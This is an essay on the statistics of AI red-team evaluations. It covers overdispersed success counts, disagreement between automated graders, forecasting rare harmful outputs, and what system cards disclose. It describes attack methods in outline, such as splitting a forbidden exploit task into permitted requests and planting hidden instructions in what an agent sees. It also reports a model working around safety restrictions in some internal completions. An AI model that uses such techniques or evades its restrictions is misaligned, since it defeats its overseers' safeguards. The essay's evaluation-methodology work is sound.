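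If the concern is what most attackers can do, the median or the share of people with at least one success is better. The share is especially useful when one success is nearly as bad as ten, such as when a model reveals how to make a weapon. Here the share is nearly the same for both models, because almost everyone had at least one success against each. A higher threshold, such as four successes, does separate the models, but the evaluator should choose it before seeing the scores.

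The highest score shows what the best attacker achieved, but it tends to rise with the number of people tested. Similarly, the highest score among versions of a model tends to rise with the number of versions tested. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever saved version scored highest. This is a cautious way to check whether any version has a capability, but to compare two models on these results, readers would also need to know how many versions of each Anthropic tested.

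### What counts as one event

The count also depends on who or what decides whether an attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3, two open models from Meta. The HarmBench classifier counted 23 successful attacks on Llama-2 and 10 on Llama-3, a Llama-3 to Llama-2 ratio of 0.43. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 18 and 40, a ratio of 2.2. Switching evaluators changed the ratio about as much as the person with 64 successes does in the invented data.

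When the first author labelled the responses by hand, the counts differed little, at 22 and 26. The evaluators' errors were concentrated in a few topics. OpenAI's tool flagged 32 apparent refusals by Llama-3, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama-3 responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Reading the flagged responses would reveal the wrongly flagged refusals, but finding the missed misinformation would require checking unflagged responses too.

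Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a few cases can support several different counts. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software vulnerabilities, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that one of the 11 involved only permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, each time with help from a second, weaker model.

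The count is 11 if an event is a reported break, 10 if it is a split-up task, 4 if it is a working exploit, and 0 if it is an exploit that Fable 5.1 produced alone. Anthropic emphasises the zero, but real attackers can also use a second model, so the four working exploits matter too. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved comparable results unaided, which a control group working without Fable 5.1 could test. Under a Poisson model with a constant rate, zero events in 74 hours is still compatible with a rate as high as one every 25 hours.

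### Keeping, down-weighting or removing an extreme count

One reason to keep an extreme count is that each real success it includes is a failure of the safeguards. Keeping every count also prevents the analyst from dropping inconvenient results. But in a small group, the estimate then depends on whether one unusual person happened to take part, so it needs an interval wide enough to reflect that.

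Analysts can choose a down-weighting rule in advance, and down-weighting limits the effect of unnoticed errors. The capped residuals that gave a ratio of 0.51 are an example, but they can't be used to estimate total harm.

Removing a count is right only when it does not measure the quantity being estimated. Removal is also the easiest choice to abuse, because people look harder for faults in results they dislike.

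The best choice depends on where the 64 came from. If the red teamer found one jailbreak and used it 64 times, these successes are real and belong in the average. The report should also give the number of distinct attacks, because one fix might prevent all 64. If every other success used a different attack, the red teamers found 40 attacks on the old model and 17 on the new one. The new model has fewer known weaknesses, but one of them is easy to exploit repeatedly.

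An evaluator could describe such a jailbreak by the four properties Anthropic uses to rate severity: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

Now suppose the person had only 2 successes and the logging software recorded each of them 32 times. Correcting the count to 2 changes the ratio to 0.45. Removing the person gives almost the same ratio, 0.44, but discards a valid score. The evaluator should search every log for duplicates, including those with ordinary totals, because correcting only the extreme score would help whichever model had it.

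In a third version of the story, a faulty grader marks every response in one test scenario as a success. The evaluator should drop that scenario for both models and all twenty people, along with the time they spent on it. Dropping only the person with 64 would leave the same fault in the other scores. Anthropic made a similar change to an automated test of its safeguards against cyberattacks. It removed two tasks that no longer worked in a new test environment, added seven others, and reran the test on three earlier models as well as Fable 5.1.

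Some faults don't produce extreme counts. Gray Swan, which runs automated attacks on Anthropic's models, found that some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason before answering. A check for outliers would not have revealed the mislabelling, because the resulting counts looked ordinary.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to count

An evaluator may also have too few extreme cases. A behaviour that appears in one of every 100,000 conversations will probably not show up in a test of 1,000, but it will appear often after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by estimating an elicitation probability, *p*, for each query instead of recording a yes or no. *p* is the chance that one sampled response to the query shows the behaviour. A query can have a measurable *p* even if it has never produced a harmful answer.

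The method extrapolates from the queries with the highest values of *p*. It first converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially. If *S*(ψ) is that share, then

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the score that one query in *n* will exceed, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for ψ. Converting back to probabilities, −log *p* shrinks as a power of *n*.

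In an invented example, one query in 100 has a *p* above 0.0003 and one in 1,000 has a *p* above 0.018. The values of −log *p* are about 8 and 4, so −log *p* halves with each tenfold increase in *n*. It is therefore forecast to be 2 for one query in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000, which gives *p* values of 0.14 and 0.37. An evaluation of 1,000 queries in which no query succeeds even 2% of the time could thus lead to a forecast that a large deployment will contain queries that succeed more than a third of the time.

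The chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If each query has a small probability of producing a harmful response, the number of harmful responses approximately follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the sum of those probabilities. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 probability, the expected count is 1 and the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%, so the total risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low.

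In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −log *p* is lognormal. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

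| Forecast | Ten highest scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with *p* above a threshold (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline does worse because ordinary queries determine its fit, and these provide little information about the extremes. It also underestimated the highest *p* in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the other method, and underestimates are the more dangerous error for a safety decision.

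An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because that takes little compute. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. Its average error for the highest *p* was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

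The forecasts depend on only ten scores, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for future work. A report that uses the method should therefore repeat the forecast on different samples of queries and give the range of results. The method also assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test, which is false when attackers adapt, for instance when a reusable jailbreak spreads. The method can't help with the comparison of twenty red teamers either, because the ten highest scores would be half the data.

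### What system cards disclose

AI companies publish their safety test results in documents called system cards. The most useful count data in Anthropic's 2026 card come from tests in which Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, hid instructions in what a model saw while operating a computer. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 per model. Anthropic reports both the success rate and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table shows results for models tested without an additional filter against such attacks. The counts and the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

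| Model | Successes | Scenarios with any | Dispersion statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2 | 2 of 14 | 0.9 |
| Opus 5, with thinking | 5 | 1 of 14 | 5.0 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 100 | 4 of 14 | at least 19 |

These two published numbers give a lower bound on the dispersion statistic. If *s* successes fall in *c* of *N* equally tested scenarios, the statistic is at least *s*(*N*/*c* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which it equals when those *c* scenarios share the successes equally. For Opus 5 without thinking, the bound is 100 × 2.5/13, or about 19, so a Poisson standard error for its success rate would be at least 4.4 times too small.

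The first two rows also show that counting scenarios instead of attacks can reverse a ranking. Fable 5.1 had fewer successful attacks than Opus 5 with thinking, but in more scenarios. Removing one scenario would leave Opus 5 with no successful attacks. Anthropic rightly says the difference is indistinguishable from noise.

When Fable 5.1's safety filters flag a request, an older model can answer it instead. On a benchmark built from Gray Swan's public contests, attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs that the older model handled and four times in 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Anthropic concludes that switching models does not reduce robustness on this benchmark, but the counts are too small to show this. The ratio of the older model's rate to Fable 5.1's is 0.83, with a Poisson interval from 0.09 to 7.4, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction.

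Switching models seems to have greatly affected the results of Shade's coding tests. Attacks succeeded in 9.8% of the requests that the older model answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The filters determined which requests went to the older model, so the two groups may have differed in difficulty. A single success rate for "Fable 5.1" would hide that the older model handled 95% of the requests.

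Anthropic gives margins of error for some results but not for the Shade tests. For the contest benchmark, it also reports the chance of at least one success within several attempts. Against Opus 5, this chance was 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for fifteen. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the figure for fifteen would be about 5.8%. The reported 4.8% is lower, which suggests that some scenarios are easier to attack than others.

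OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for tests with fixed jailbreak prompts. It also reports how often the model withstands all *n* attempts by attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The card's overview gives that ratio without the number of flags. If the counts were 100 and 200, the Poisson interval around 0.5 would run from 0.39 to 0.64, and if they were 10 and 20, from 0.23 to 1.07. A few tasks that each produced many flags would widen either interval, so the number of tasks with any flag would be useful too.

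The evidence on Google is indirect. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's cards with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, and Simula found similar limitations in the other two companies' cards.

The company results discussed here are mostly shares of attempts or responses that failed. None comes from a Poisson regression or any other count model. Reporting shares avoids the worst effects of a misapplied Poisson model, but it doesn't account for repeated attempts in the same scenario.

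### What existing guidance covers

Most statistical guidance for AI evaluations also concerns proportions. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note that common jailbreak data sets have only 100 to 500 prompts. With 75 successes in 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 58%. They endorse Miller's 2024 call for evaluators to report uncertainty, which they say researchers rarely do.

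Sampling error is only part of that uncertainty. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with several reasonable software settings, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. NIST's advice to disclose a statistical model's assumptions also applies to counts.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the most detailed guidance on reporting counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI companies and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine described how the trials depended on each other.

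In an older document, Anthropic reported harmful results for Claude 2 on 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur notes that the rate per response, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from these figures. But if one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad, or 0.2% to 1.2%.

Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the unit of each trial, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within clusters and an interval that allows for that correlation. When an attacker adapts each attempt to the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts.

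This is a sound rule for the number of independent units, but the template records only whether each trial produced harm. For the invented red teamers, it would show 10 successful campaigns out of 10 against the old model and 9 out of 10 against the new one. It would record the person with 64 successes the same way as someone with one. This makes no difference in tests that find no harm, which Kaur designed the template for, but the template can't replace an analysis of counts.

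Kaur's required sample sizes also grow when counts are overdispersed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 independent prompts per model, which would produce about 37 harmful responses from one model and 18 from the other. With a dispersion statistic of 19, the evaluator would need roughly 19 times as much data, and it would have to come from new scenarios rather than more attempts in the same ones.

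### A checklist

The table lists what a report should state about an important count, with example answers for the invented red teamers. Items marked "Inference" follow from earlier calculations in this report, not from published guidance.

| Item | For the invented red teamers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand and definition of an event | Average successes per person, with a written test for success | Wan and colleagues for the definition, inference for the estimand |
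| Unit and exposure | One person, with equal testing time for all | Kaur for the unit, inference for exposure |
| Number of independent units | 20, or fewer if people shared attacks | Kaur |
| Full distribution | All 20 scores | Inference |
| Share from the top units | One person had 64 of 120 successes | Inference |
| Dispersion statistic | 24.4, or 0.43 without that person | Inference |
| Results from two models | Quasi-Poisson and negative binomial | Inference, as in Kalu and colleagues' study |
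| Deletion by unit and by cluster | The ratio falls from 2.0 to 0.44 | Broderick and colleagues, Delabie and Goplerud |
| Account of each extreme case | One jailbreak, used 64 times | Delabie and Goplerud |
| Choices fixed in advance | Estimand, exclusions, clusters and models | Kaur |

If space is short, the unit, the top share and the result of deletion are the most valuable items to report. They take one or two sentences and would alert readers to most of the problems described here. Analysts who fix their choices in advance can still investigate surprises. The report can present the planned analysis first and label anything added later.

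### A sample paragraph

The following paragraph reports the invented data and adds two invented details, that one jailbreak produced all 64 successes and that other testers could reproduce it.

> Ten red teamers tested the old model and ten others tested the new one, for the same length of time. There were 40 successes against the old model and 80 against the new one. One tester accounted for 64 of the 80 successes against the new model, all with variants of a single jailbreak, which two other testers later reproduced. Before testing began, the evaluation plan named the average number of successes per tester as the main result. That average was 2.0 times as high against the new model, but the 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 14.9 (quasi-Poisson, dispersion statistic 24.4), so the test does not establish whether the average rose or fell. A negative binomial model gives the same ratio, with an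 interval from 0.73 to 5.5. Without that tester, the ratio is 0.44 (Poisson interval 0.25 to 0.79). With everyone included, the median fell from 4 to 2. Most testers found the new model harder to attack, but it has at least one weakness that attackers can exploit repeatedly.

### The costs of saying more

Some of this information could help attackers. A company has good reason to withhold the text of a working jailbreak, at least until it has a fix. The company can still report that the jailbreak exists, how many successes it produced, how many tasks it worked on and whether other testers could reproduce it.

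Contracts can also restrict disclosure. Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to review a draft of the 2026 card's alignment section, and published the review. It mentioned two incidents that the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe them and considered neither as concerning as the incident it did report. Readers can't check that judgement, but they know that two more cases exist. A company can routinely disclose that much by including withheld incidents in its totals.

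Usage figures are commercially sensitive, but without them readers can learn little about total harm from a rate. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions within the company. That could mean up to 1,000 cases in ten million completions, or up to 100,000 in a billion. Knowing the number of completions even to the nearest power of ten would let readers estimate the maximum number of cases.

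In a small team, a full list of scores may identify individual red teamers to their colleagues. Grouping the scores into bands, such as 0, 1 to 3, 4 to 9 and 10 or more, protects the red teamers somewhat. The report should still give the highest score, because a top band of "10 or more" would hide the difference between 10 and 64.

An independent reviewer could examine the full counts, logs and transcripts in confidence and report publicly whether a few cases decide the result. The company would have to set aside time and grant access, and outsiders would have to trust the reviewer.
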